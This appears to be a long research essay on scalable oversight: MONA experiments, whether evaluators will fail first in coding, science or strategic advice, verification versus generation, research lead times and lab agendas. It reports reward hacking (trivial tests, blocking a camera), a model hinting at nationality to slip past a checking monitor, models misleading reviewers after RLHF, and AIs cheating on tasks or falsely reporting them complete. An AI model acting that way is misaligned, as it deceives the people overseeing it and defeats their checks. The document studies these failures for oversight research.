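Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code passed. The model trained with MONA received less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, thorough tests.

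In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided which to accept. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances as a low debt burden for a Welsh applicant and as leaving very little disposable income for an English one. A second model, which checked the rewritten applications for mentions of nationality, almost never flagged one. The MONA model didn't learn to hint at nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

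The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that an agent with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

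In the first two settings, the ordinary system received the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA system and still learned to cheat. Step-by-step rewards therefore don't remove the incentive to cheat if training also lets later rewards influence earlier steps. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how often such cheating would arise elsewhere, because the researchers designed each setting to reward it.

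The approval in the grid came from a perfect overseer. Heath also replaced that overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA system can learn only plans whose steps look promising to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the program not to play it.

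Opinions differ on how much capability this would sacrifice. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, suspects that the loss is "potentially infinite" for the kind of advanced AI he expects, because it couldn't do anything significant. Farquhar and colleagues think the sacrifice could be worthwhile once a hidden bad strategy might be catastrophic, but they advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. The loss may be smaller for advice than for autonomous agents, because directors who can't see why a plan would work may reject it anyway.

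Under MONA, a system can also gain by persuading the overseer that its current step is better than it is. The accompanying post, also called *MONA*, recommends steps small enough that each can do only limited damage. But smaller steps require more judging. One reader of the post imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion basic actions, which would take ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). If an AI overseer wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each action, judging the actions would take a thousand times as much text as performing them.

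### The market-entry plan, step by step

To supervise the Brazil memo this way, the company would first divide it into steps and decide who can judge each one.

| Step | Who could judge it now | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate demand from import and sales figures | An analyst with the same figures | Time |
| Work out import duties and safety rules | A Brazilian trade lawyer | Expertise |
| Choose among three possible partners | Someone who knows Brazilian retail | Expertise |
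| Predict how the main rival will respond | Nobody reliably | Missing outcomes |
| Recommend entering, waiting or staying out | The directors, where it depends on their aims | Missing outcomes |

An evaluator can judge the second and third steps without waiting three years, but needs specialist knowledge to do so. Uesato and colleagues expected this trade-off. A developer can train a system to design computer chips by measuring how much power each design uses, but judging each design decision takes an expert in chip layout. Uesato and colleagues suggest working with experts, training people, or using methods such as debate. Process supervision of strategy would then depend on the methods that the matching argument assigns to science.

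For the fourth step, an evaluator can check whether the memo covers what the rival did when other foreign firms arrived. This helps her judge the quality of the reasoning, but she may still have no idea whether the prediction is right.

Approving every step doesn't guarantee a good plan either. If the memo leaves out the safety rule on ovens, the evaluator has no bad step to reject. The demand estimate, the prices and the partner's profit margin might also depend on a stable currency, so a fall in the exchange rate would make all three wrong. The company could require two more steps, one listing what could stop the venture and one naming the assumptions that several steps share. An evaluator would need considerable expertise to notice what those lists left out.

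### Combining approval with results

Process supervision in this strict form conflicts with outcome prediction, which trains a system on what happened. *Decision making and accountability*, an essay about human decision-makers, warns that judging people by results can make lucky decisions look brilliant and hide good strategies that failed. But it rejects ignoring results altogether. An evaluator who never sees results may keep approving steps that sound wise but don't work.

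Farquhar and colleagues showed how approval based on results can fail. In the loan setting, they had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and based approval of the summary on the quality of the copy's decision. The model in training again learned to hint at nationality, and the frozen copy acted on the hints. They raise a similar concern about the hindsight simulation that Liang and colleagues used to train a shopping chatbot. It can discourage flattery within a single answer, but rewarding simulated results could reward a trick spread over several steps.

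A developer could avoid some of this danger by using separate systems for forecasting and advice. The forecaster would learn to predict public events that it can't influence, which makes its results hard to manipulate. The adviser would learn only from the approval of an overseer, who would consult the forecaster before deciding whether to approve a plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept prediction markets as a source of approval, but warn that traders can spot a trick and bet on its success. If the overseer asks whether the venture will report a profit in its first year, an accurate forecast may favour the partner who pays up front and claims the money back later. The overseer might do better to ask whether that partner's other clients will still be working with it in three years.

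Resolved forecasts could also help people learn which steps deserve approval.

1. Researchers collect forecasts about public events, along with the reasoning behind each one, and wait for the events.
2. They look for features of the reasoning that go with better scores.
3. They turn those features into rules for the overseer.
4. The overseer applies the rules to the adviser's new steps without seeing where those steps lead.

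Suppose researchers have 1,000 scored forecasts, and half of them started from how often similar events had happened. That half has an average Brier score of 0.18, and the other half 0.22. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference has a standard error of about 0.013, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 forecasts, the standard error would be 0.04, as large as the difference.

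The closest evidence that results can teach people or models to recognise good steps comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, yet its outputs matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several weaker overseers score an agent's possible actions, and observed failures determine how heavily their warnings count. This method worked on coding tasks and text-based games, where failures show up quickly.

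Rules learned from forecasts could also lose their value once a developer trains on them. Good forecasters may start from past frequencies because they think carefully, but an adviser rewarded for mentioning past frequencies could do so without using them. If the developer updates the rules with results from the adviser's own plans, the method moves back towards ordinary reinforcement learning, and choosing partners who pay up front may start to count as good judgement.

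## Why researchers disagree about which domain fails first

Different steps of the Brazil memo run into different limits, so it is hard to say which limit strategic advice meets first. It is even harder to say whether the people judging such advice will go wrong before or after the people judging code and science. The matching argument depends on the answer, because it bases research priorities on evaluators failing first in coding, then in science, then in strategic advice. Researchers who have written about related questions imply several other orders, and much of the disagreement comes from their answering different questions.

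### The rival orders

Bodkin and colleagues come closest to the matching argument. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. Besides their review data, they cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. They also cite Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. But the forecast covers only AI research, so it doesn't show whether coding will fail before strategic advice.

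In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues gave reasons to expect nearly the reverse. They argue that when people consistently judge a fuzzy task badly, an AI system that learns from their judgements picks up the same mistakes, so reviewers don't notice them. In most fields later results would expose such a mistake, but in alignment research the developer may release a dangerous system before that happens.

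Measuring whether an AI system is safe is one such task. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead run honesty tests or study weaker models, and someone must then judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. The directors of the kitchen-equipment company are in a similar position when they judge a plan by its reasoning because they can't see its result. Bowkis and colleagues discuss only alignment research and don't rank coding, science and strategy, but if they are right about tasks of this kind, evaluation of strategic advice is already failing.

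The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was informative, a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer. Carlsmith considers conceptual research the hardest to evaluate, because people have persistently disagreed about it and made less clear progress.

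Carlsmith ranks kinds of work by how hard they are to evaluate, but he doesn't forecast when oversight of any of them will fail. If the hardest domain to evaluate failed first, his ranking would put strategic advice first, science second and the most measurable kinds of coding last. He also doubts that conceptual research will prove much harder to automate. He finds current AI systems better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

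Two alignment researchers expect human judgement to remain the scarce resource. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. He thinks fuzzy tasks such as choosing promising research may become the bottleneck. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, but people still have to decide which directions matter and whether a precise question captures the original worry. He doesn't expect that to change within 18 months.

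A domain can be a bottleneck on progress without oversight failing there. If people keep making strategic decisions because AI systems can't yet make them well, there is little AI strategy to oversee. Africa's forecast is therefore compatible with oversight failing first in coding, where people have already handed over most of the work.

### What people mean by failure

Evaluation can fail because reviewers can't keep up, nobody responsible understands the work any more, or serious errors go unnoticed. A rough reading of the evidence suggests that coding, science and strategic advice would fail in a different order for each of these reasons.

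| Kind of failure | Coding | Science | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can't keep up | Already visible at some companies | Likely once agents run experiments in bulk | Unlikely while a company makes few large decisions |
| Nobody responsible understands the work | Early signs | Common when non-specialists are in charge | Less likely, because directors can read a memo |
| Serious errors get through unnoticed | Uncertain, though tests and users catch many | Depends on how easily others can test the claim | Probably common already, including in human advice |

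Bodkin and colleagues focus mostly on the first two. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work. They quote one Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and the employee realises they no longer know what they have been doing. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who propose a minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. A team that promptly approves everything would have no backlog but could still fall below that level.

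Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with unnoticed errors, which don't show up in a review queue. Someone who counts waiting pull requests will conclude that coding is failing and strategic advice is fine, partly because strategic advice has no queue to count.

A fair comparison would use one definition of failure in all three domains. Chan and colleagues, whose proposals Bodkin and colleagues discuss, suggest that AI companies record each defect they find, how severe it was, who or what had reviewed it and how long it went unnoticed. Consultants and laboratories could keep similar records. If the share of serious errors that reviewers approve rose quickly in coding and stayed level elsewhere, that would be evidence against the view that strategic advice fails first, while a share that was already much higher in advice would be evidence against the view that coding does. Chan and colleagues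 accept that such records arrive late. The records would also be least complete for strategic advice, where many errors are never discovered.

### Capability grows where checking is easy

Good tests help an evaluator, but they also help a developer train a better system. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

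- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

The payment patch has most of these properties, at least for the behavior its tests cover. The enzyme claim has the first, but the experiment that would settle it might take months. The Brazil memo has almost none of them.

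This gives coding an advantage and a disadvantage in the same race. Let a be the difficulty of the work AI can do now, e the difficulty of the hardest work people can reliably evaluate, and T the number of months in which a doubles. If e stays fixed, AI outgrows its evaluators after

T × log₂(e/a) months.

Knowing which domain is easier to evaluate doesn't settle which fails first, because the order also depends on how fast AI improves in each. In an invented example, the ratio of evaluators' limit to AI ability (e/a) is 64 in coding and 4 in strategy. If AI ability doubles every 4 months in coding and every 18 months in strategy, AI outgrows evaluators after 24 months in coding and 36 in strategy, so coding fails first. If ability in strategy doubles every 9 months instead, evaluators there last only 18 months and strategy fails first.

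In reality, e also changes. Wei notes that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems that delay valuable automation. Both effects should help coding more than strategy for now, because tests take little effort to write and better ones are useful immediately.

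Tests help people evaluate code only on the qualities the tests cover. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build but which any layperson can quickly confirm is working. The layperson can confirm this only for the features she can see, and can't tell whether the site protects people's passwords or whether another engineer could safely change the code. An AI system trained on the visible features may become excellent at them while people know little about the rest. So Wei's argument makes it plausible that AI will outgrow human review early in coding, but only on the qualities that tests miss.

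Researchers could check this by giving reviewers a fixed number of hours with work from successive models and counting how many known faults they find. If the count fell faster for code than for scientific claims, rapid progress in coding would be outweighing the benefit of good tests. A steady count for code would suggest that easy checking helps evaluators keep finding faults, even though it also helps the models improve faster.

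### Whether checking is easier than producing

A more general dispute about how easy it is to check solutions underlies these forecasts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to this question. By his account, Christiano thinks checking a solution is generally easy, which would let people delegate almost any kind of work. Wentworth does not think checking is generally easy. Leike has taken a position close to Christiano's on technical research, provided that AI critics help the evaluator, but he is less hopeful about philosophy.

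In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives a counterexample from computer science to the claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. He argues that people believe checking is easier because they are thinking of problems chosen for being easy to check.

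A reply to his post offers a practical way round this. An evaluator can send back a program that is too convoluted to judge and ask for one that obviously stops. The same policy suits code review, since an engineer can reject a patch she can't follow, and a clearer one usually exists. It suits strategic advice less well, because no rewriting will let the directors confirm that entering Brazil is the right decision. If they reject every memo they can't verify, they will get no advice at all. This is a reason to expect evaluation of code to fail later than evaluation of strategy.

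Wentworth says that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure, because the verifier has to rule out every possible attack. The respondent accepts that finding a vulnerability is hard but holds that confirming one is easy once somebody points it out, which AI systems can do. The respondent had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone explained it. Another commenter objects that confirming faults one at a time never shows that none remain.

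Wentworth also points to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers explain the flaws in each other's cases. This suggests that people often can't recognise a flaw even after someone has shown it to them. A commenter replies that juries may misunderstand the legal test or choose to ignore it, so their record is weak evidence about reasoning. In Carlsmith's cleaner example, a large team of ordinary online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the work into small tasks and AI systems debated the difficult points for them.

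He also notes that people rarely judge work only by reading it. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Without that assurance, she needs to check more of the paper herself. People who find reviewing easier than writing in everyday life may therefore overestimate how easily they can review AI work.

Some domains could fail before others even if neither side is right about checking in general. One reply proposes looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise after someone points them out. Researchers could do this in each domain by showing reviewers a true criticism and a plausible false one, then timing how long they take to tell which is true. If reviewers needed minutes for code, specialists needed an afternoon for science, and no one did better than chance on strategy, AI critics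 would be protecting coding much better than strategy. If explained flaws in code often took days to confirm, that advantage would largely disappear.

### How quickly the world corrects a mistake

A bad evaluator does limited damage if real-world results soon correct her mistakes. Carlsmith credits much of science's success to experiments and formal methods, and observes that fields struggle without them. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, theoretical physicists sometimes debate ideas that have no testable predictions, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. He includes business strategy among the domains that eventually produce a measurable result, in this case profit, though such results come slowly and infrequently.

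By this standard coding looks safest, since a fault that breaks the online shop may come to light within an hour. But fast correction doesn't guarantee that few errors are in circulation. The number of undiscovered errors at any moment is roughly

(new errors per month) × (average months before discovery).

If a large software company merges 100 serious faults a month and each stays hidden for two months, it has about 200 undiscovered faults at any time. If its advisers make two bad recommendations a month and each takes three years to become apparent, it is acting on about 72 bad recommendations. Coding has more undiscovered errors, even though the company finds them eighteen times faster. However, one bad recommendation may do more harm than all the software faults together.

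The averages also hide the worst cases. A crash is easy to notice, but a security hole may stay hidden until an attacker uses it. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about alignment research, where the event that reveals a mistake could itself be a catastrophe. Evaluators in either field can't count on learning from experience. How long an error stays hidden and how much harm it could do therefore matter more than the domain it occurs in.

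Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this with projects that people have already finished but that the AI system hasn't seen in training, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for outcomes. Evaluators would judge the system's conclusions at an early stage, and the completed project would show whether they judged correctly. If evaluators did as well on projects with slow feedback as on those with fast feedback, people who expect oversight to fail first in strategic advice would lose one of their main reasons. The test would be less decisive for business decisions, because a past success may have been luck.

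### Domains contain several kinds of task

Coding, science and strategy each include both crisp and fuzzy tasks, but the rankings above treat each domain as one kind of work. A scientist may offer a proof that a program can check, and a market-entry plan depends partly on import duties that a lawyer can look up. Even code that looks crisp often involves decisions that nobody wrote down.

Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as crisp, but add that such tasks involve many judgement calls. An agent that searches for weaknesses in an AI system has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting in which they might appear and interpret what happens. It could also make a mistake that a person is unlikely to make. For example, if it named a file "scheming_test.py", the code would run perfectly, but the experiment would be worthless because the name would reveal to the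 system that it was being tested.

Measures can mislead too. People now usually invent the measures of progress that agents try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent their own in time, and a flaw in one of these would spread to all the later research that relied on it. It would still be clear whether the number had gone up, but whether it was the right number to use would be as unclear as anything in the Brazil memo.

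Tasks can also become easier to evaluate. Carlsmith notes that researchers once had to argue about deceptive AI in the abstract, and that more capable models have since let them test some of those ideas. A ranking of domains can therefore go out of date even if it was once right.

The mix of crisp and fuzzy judgements also affects how accurate human evaluators appear to be. If people judge crisp tasks with 95% accuracy and fuzzy ones with 60%, they would be right 88% of the time in coding if four fifths of the judgements there are crisp, and 67% of the time in strategy if only one fifth are. If AI tools then took over three quarters of the crisp judgements in coding, people would be left with equal numbers of each kind. Their accuracy would drop to 77.5%, and coding review would seem to be failing even though nobody's judgement had become worse.

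Researchers could test whether domains matter by sorting tasks both by domain and by how much experts agree about them, then checking which better predicts evaluators' mistakes. If evaluators judged coding tasks that experts disagree about roughly as badly as strategy tasks that experts disagree about, asking which domain fails first would be the wrong question. If they still judged the coding tasks better, domain would help predict where evaluators fail.

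### Training on approval moves the limit

Evaluators' limits can change during training, because training on their judgements changes the output they have to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that after standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, models became better at convincing people who had a few minutes per answer, but no better at the tasks themselves. People approved wrong answers more often on both reading questions and programming problems.

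Those models are now old, but some newer ones show related behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The testers deliberately made these tasks impossible, so the figures don't measure how often either model cheats in ordinary work.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes his experience with more ordinary but still demanding work. He believes that AI systems' ability to make their work look good is improving faster than their ability to do the work, especially where it is hard to check. The systems skipped difficult parts of a task and reported that it was complete. AI reviewers didn't reliably help, partly because runs in which the AI cheated accomplished less but looked better.

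More errors can get past reviewers even as a system improves. For example, an early version might give wrong answers 30% of the time, with reviewers catching two thirds of them. Reviewers then approve 80% of all answers, made up of the 70% that are right and 10% that are wrong. After more training, the system is wrong only 20% of the time, but reviewers catch just a quarter of its errors. They now approve 95% of all answers, made up of the 80% that are right and 15% that are wrong. Accuracy has risen by 10 points, but approval has risen by 15 because more errors get through.

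Greenblatt's account supports the view that hard-to-check domains fail first, but it is one person's experience, mainly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them long, difficult projects without supervision, and he acknowledges that typical users would see fewer problems. He found that their work on conceptual and writing tasks looked very low-effort. Evaluators may find work that poor easy to reject, so persuasion might not yet be the main problem in the domains most like strategy.

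His predictions offer a way to test the view. He gives about a 70% chance that the exact problems he saw will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they will be almost gone. But he thinks it very likely that similar ones will persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is little easier than doing the work. If overselling faded in ordinary software but persisted on those tasks, that would support putting strategy-like work first. If it faded equally in both, the case for that order would weaken considerably. Either way, someone would need to establish which answers were right without relying on the reviewers who approved them.

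### Little data on strategic ability

Any forecast that compares coding with strategy requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving at each. Coding has many such measurements. METR's widely cited time horizons, for example, estimate the length of task at which AI systems fail half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks come mainly from software, so the trend is weak evidence of how soon an AI system could plan a company's entry into Brazil.

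Wei helps explain the gap by observing that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade had clear answers that people could check quickly, in large numbers and with little noise. Benchmarks without those properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have the least data on progress in the domains where evaluation is hardest. Forecasting contests are a partial exception, but they measure predictions of public events over short periods rather than the quality of advice.

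In the earlier example, changing the doubling time for strategic ability from 18 months to 9 reversed the order. Nobody has measured that doubling time, so confident claims about when strategic advice from AI will become too advanced for human evaluators to judge rest largely on analogy with software. Simulated businesses or strategy games could supply some of the missing data, though a game with fixed rules is much easier to score than a real market. If successive models improved as steadily in these tests as they have in software, we would have good reason to expect evaluators to lose the ability to judge strategic advice soon after they lose the ability to judge code, or even before. Slow or erratic progress would make the order in the matching argument more credible.

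## Whether the earliest limit deserves the most urgent research

Even if better data showed that evaluators will fail first in coding, then in science, then in strategic advice, the matching argument would still need its last premise, that the earliest limit deserves the most urgent research. That premise doesn't account for how long the research takes.

### The latest starting date

The latest starting date for a method is the last moment at which researchers can begin work and still have it ready when evaluators need it:

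latest starting date = date the limit binds − lead time.

In this invented case, the limits bind in the order that the matching argument predicts.

| Domain | Limit binds | Lead time | Latest starting date | Ready if work starts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2026 | 1 year | 2025 | 2027, one year late |
| Science | 2028 | 3 years | 2025 | 2029, one year late |
| Strategic advice | 2030 | 6 years | 2024 | 2032, two years late |

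Work on strategic advice had to start first, although its limit binds last. This work must start before work on coding whenever its extra lead time (five years here) exceeds the gap between the two binding dates (four years). If the method for strategic advice took only four years to develop, work on it could start last, in 2026. The earliest limit therefore deserves the most urgent research when lead times are roughly equal, but not when the methods for later limits take much longer to develop.

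Actual lead times are hard to estimate. OpenAI published its first experiments with critique models in 2022 and was reviewing all its internal pull requests with AI by late 2025, which suggests a lead time of about three years. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Eight years later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's oversight team was spending most of its effort on debate experiments it had not yet published. But starting early doesn't help much when the necessary models don't exist, and researchers spent some of those eight years waiting for models that could reason better than their judges.

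Uncertainty is a reason to start earlier than the formula suggests. Suppose the limit in strategy is equally likely to bind in 2027, 2030 or 2033, and the lead time is equally likely to be three, six or nine years. The averages are still 2030 and six years, so the formula suggests starting in 2024, but a team that starts then finishes in time in only six of the nine combinations. Starting in 2021 raises that to eight.

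### What a year of delay costs

In the example, all three starting dates have passed, so every method will be late. If an extra team could deliver any one method a year earlier, it would prevent a year of harm from undetected errors in that domain. The team should therefore work on the domain where a year of undetected errors does the most harm, which may not be the one where they started first.

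Bowkis and colleagues explain why the damage could be greatest where judgement is hardest. They consider a plan in which today's AI agents help produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next generation, an estimate of the probability that it isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. An overconfident assessment could therefore lead the developer to use a misaligned system to assess the next one. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being sound, five in a row will all be sound only 77% of the time.

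Potential damage is a reason to prioritise research on particular tasks more than on whole domains. A change that nobody has reviewed to the software that confines an AI agent could do far more damage than bad advice about selling ovens in Brazil.

### What companies will build anyway

Extra research is worth less if somebody else would soon do it. Companies already pay for AI code review because slow reviews hold up their products. If a better AI reviewer would arrive in 2028 anyway, and a charity's money would bring it six months earlier, the benefit of that money is six months' earlier use of the reviewer.

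Companies have more reason to fund some parts of code review than others. Vendors will work to reduce false alarms because programmers notice them. But when a tool misses a backdoor, programmers don't notice, so measuring missed faults could remain neglected even though coding is the best-funded domain.

Debate depends more on AI laboratories, governments and charities. *The Alignment Project*, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, and the UK government says £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Many of the fund's research questions on alignment concern scalable oversight and debate, though UK AISI warns that this mostly reflects its own and its collaborators' past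 work and doesn't signal importance. The fund also covers many other topics, so only part of the money supports debate. The fund is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

Theory may be more neglected than experiments. Sequent, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others announced in 2026, says that alignment has no large organisation focused on theory, though this claim also helps it recruit.

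In strategy, money probably goes to the kinds of advice that customers can check. Businesses and investors already use AI forecasters, whose scores they can see. A firm that sells long-range advice has less reason to pay for a way of judging it, because its customers can't tell good advice from bad and a fair test might embarrass the firm. This is a guess based on incentives, and a large consultancy or a defence ministry might see it differently.

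### When one task needs all three kinds of checking

AI-run safety research needs all three kinds of checking at once, although the three domains are treated as separate in the matching argument. Suppose an agent runs an experiment to test whether a new model is honest. Someone has to check that the code does what the agent reports, that the experiment supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion bears on how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

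If these checks succeed independently with probabilities of 95%, 80% and 60%, and the assessment is sound only when all three succeed, it will be sound 46% of the time. Raising code review from 95% to 100% would increase that to 48%, while raising the third check from 60% to 70% would increase it to 53%. Once code review is fairly good, further work on it adds little until the other checks improve.

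Coding can also deserve priority because other oversight research depends on it. Researchers can't trust their experiments on debate, for example, if the code they run might be unreliable. If code checks succeeded only 50% of the time, fixing them would help most.

But little of this requires finishing one domain before starting the next. In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team breaks proposals such as debate into *safety case sketches*, which set out the claims a developer would have to defend and leave gaps for later research to fill. The team considers most of the resulting questions independent enough for different specialists to work on in parallel. For example, a complexity theorist can study debate while psychologists study its judges.

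### Methods that relieve more than one limit

The experiments suggest that the methods overlap considerably in which limits they relieve, which makes it harder for a funder to know which method to fund for each domain.

| Method | Time | Expertise | Missing outcomes | Openness to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique models | Help if their comments are quick to check | Help by supplying facts the evaluator lacks | Little help | Mixed: expose misleading answers but add false claims |
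| Expert-assisted protocols | Save specialists' hours | Main purpose | Little help | Depends on the kind of help |
| Debate | Judge checks one disputed point | Helps, most clearly when the judge lacks a text | Tests reasons but not results | Mixed: an opponent can expose tricks or use them |
| Outcome prediction | Scoring takes almost no human time | Scorer needn't know the subject | Helps with short-range forecasts | Strong protection, since wording doesn't affect the score |
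| Process supervision | Usually takes more time | Needs experts to judge many steps | Gives feedback before the result | MONA removes the reward for tricks spread over several steps |

Critique also works outside code, since it first helped people find flaws in summaries of ordinary texts. Debate can save time even for a judge who understands everything, as in the prime-counting example.

A method's effect also depends on its details, so the same AI assistant can reduce the problem of limited expertise and worsen the problem of persuasion. Shah and Farquhar report that when Google DeepMind used AI to help people check facts, showing them evidence helped a great deal, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy.

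MONA doesn't fit the matching scheme. Shah and Farquhar describe it as an alternative to strengthening the overseer. It reduces how much depends on the overseer's judgement without improving that judgement.

A strict one-to-one matching of methods to domains therefore fails. When work on a method has to begin depends on how long the method takes to develop and how soon the first domain needs it. If debate takes three years to develop and only science needs it, in 2028, work has to begin by 2025. If coding also needs it, in 2026, work should have begun by 2023.

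Research can still be matched to evaluators' limits more loosely, by requiring at least one working method for each limit. Three of the five methods do little about missing outcomes, and the other two have serious gaps. This shortage of methods is a better reason to work on strategic advice now than any forecast of when its evaluators will fail.

### What research organisations say they are doing

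None of the main published plans ranks coding, science and strategic advice. They choose their work on other grounds.

UK AISI's agenda concentrates on training honest AI systems through scalable oversight, starting with debate. It gives three main reasons:

- a system that can deceive people could hide whatever else is wrong with it;
- honest systems could help with the rest of alignment research without sabotaging it;
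- honesty is easier to define than most other goals, and people can sometimes verify it.

This work addresses judges' limited expertise, because the judge in a debate knows less than the debaters. It also addresses judges' consistent mistakes, including those that a persuasive system could exploit. In a discussion of the agenda, a member of the team describes a protocol that assumes people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions and reports uncertainty if those mistakes could reverse the answer. For example, if five of 100 human judgements could be wrong, a conclusion drawn from them would stand only if it held no matter which five were wrong.

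The agenda acknowledges that an AI researcher could be "honest but wrong". A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, at the same institute, made that possibility their main subject. They worry about judgements that nobody can safely test against results. The institute's work now covers such judgements, but its definition of scalable oversight still doesn't mention them. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes the field as dealing with tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation.

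Google DeepMind still recommends its April 2025 approach as the best statement of its overall vision, but its priorities have moved towards current models. Shah and Farquhar explain that the team used to avoid work on the Gemini models available at the time because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that current models resemble the ones that could soon speed up AI research, so improvements may carry over. Early choices may also shape later systems, and if progress is very fast, near-future Gemini models may do that research themselves. The team's monitoring of AI agents mainly addresses evaluators' limited time, since people can't read everything the agents do, while its work on debate addresses their limited expertise. Its case for near-term work concerns which AI systems will matter, and it would apply equally to their code and their advice.

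Anthropic has concentrated on a shortage of alignment researchers, which is separate from the limits of human evaluators. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that alignment has far fewer researchers than promising directions to pursue. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI models could help alignment research keep up with the models' progress. More research labour could shorten the time needed to get every method ready, though it wouldn't make anyone a better judge of a given answer.

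OpenAI's priorities are harder to establish. A December 2025 review by Arb Research listed no public alignment agenda for the company, only one researcher's personal views. OpenAI's best-documented oversight tool, its code reviewer, addresses the limit on human evaluators' time. The company justified the tool partly by the growing volume of AI-written code.

### Whether AI can shorten the lead times

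The best evidence that it can comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and making up facts.

1. Four agents survey the published research on one fault.
2. Five more agents work on it in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
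3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the model, and all five agents see the result before they try again.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the original model's shortfall from a perfect result that the new training eliminates. The program takes the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method can't win by neglecting one of them. Scores of 90%, 90% and 0%, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

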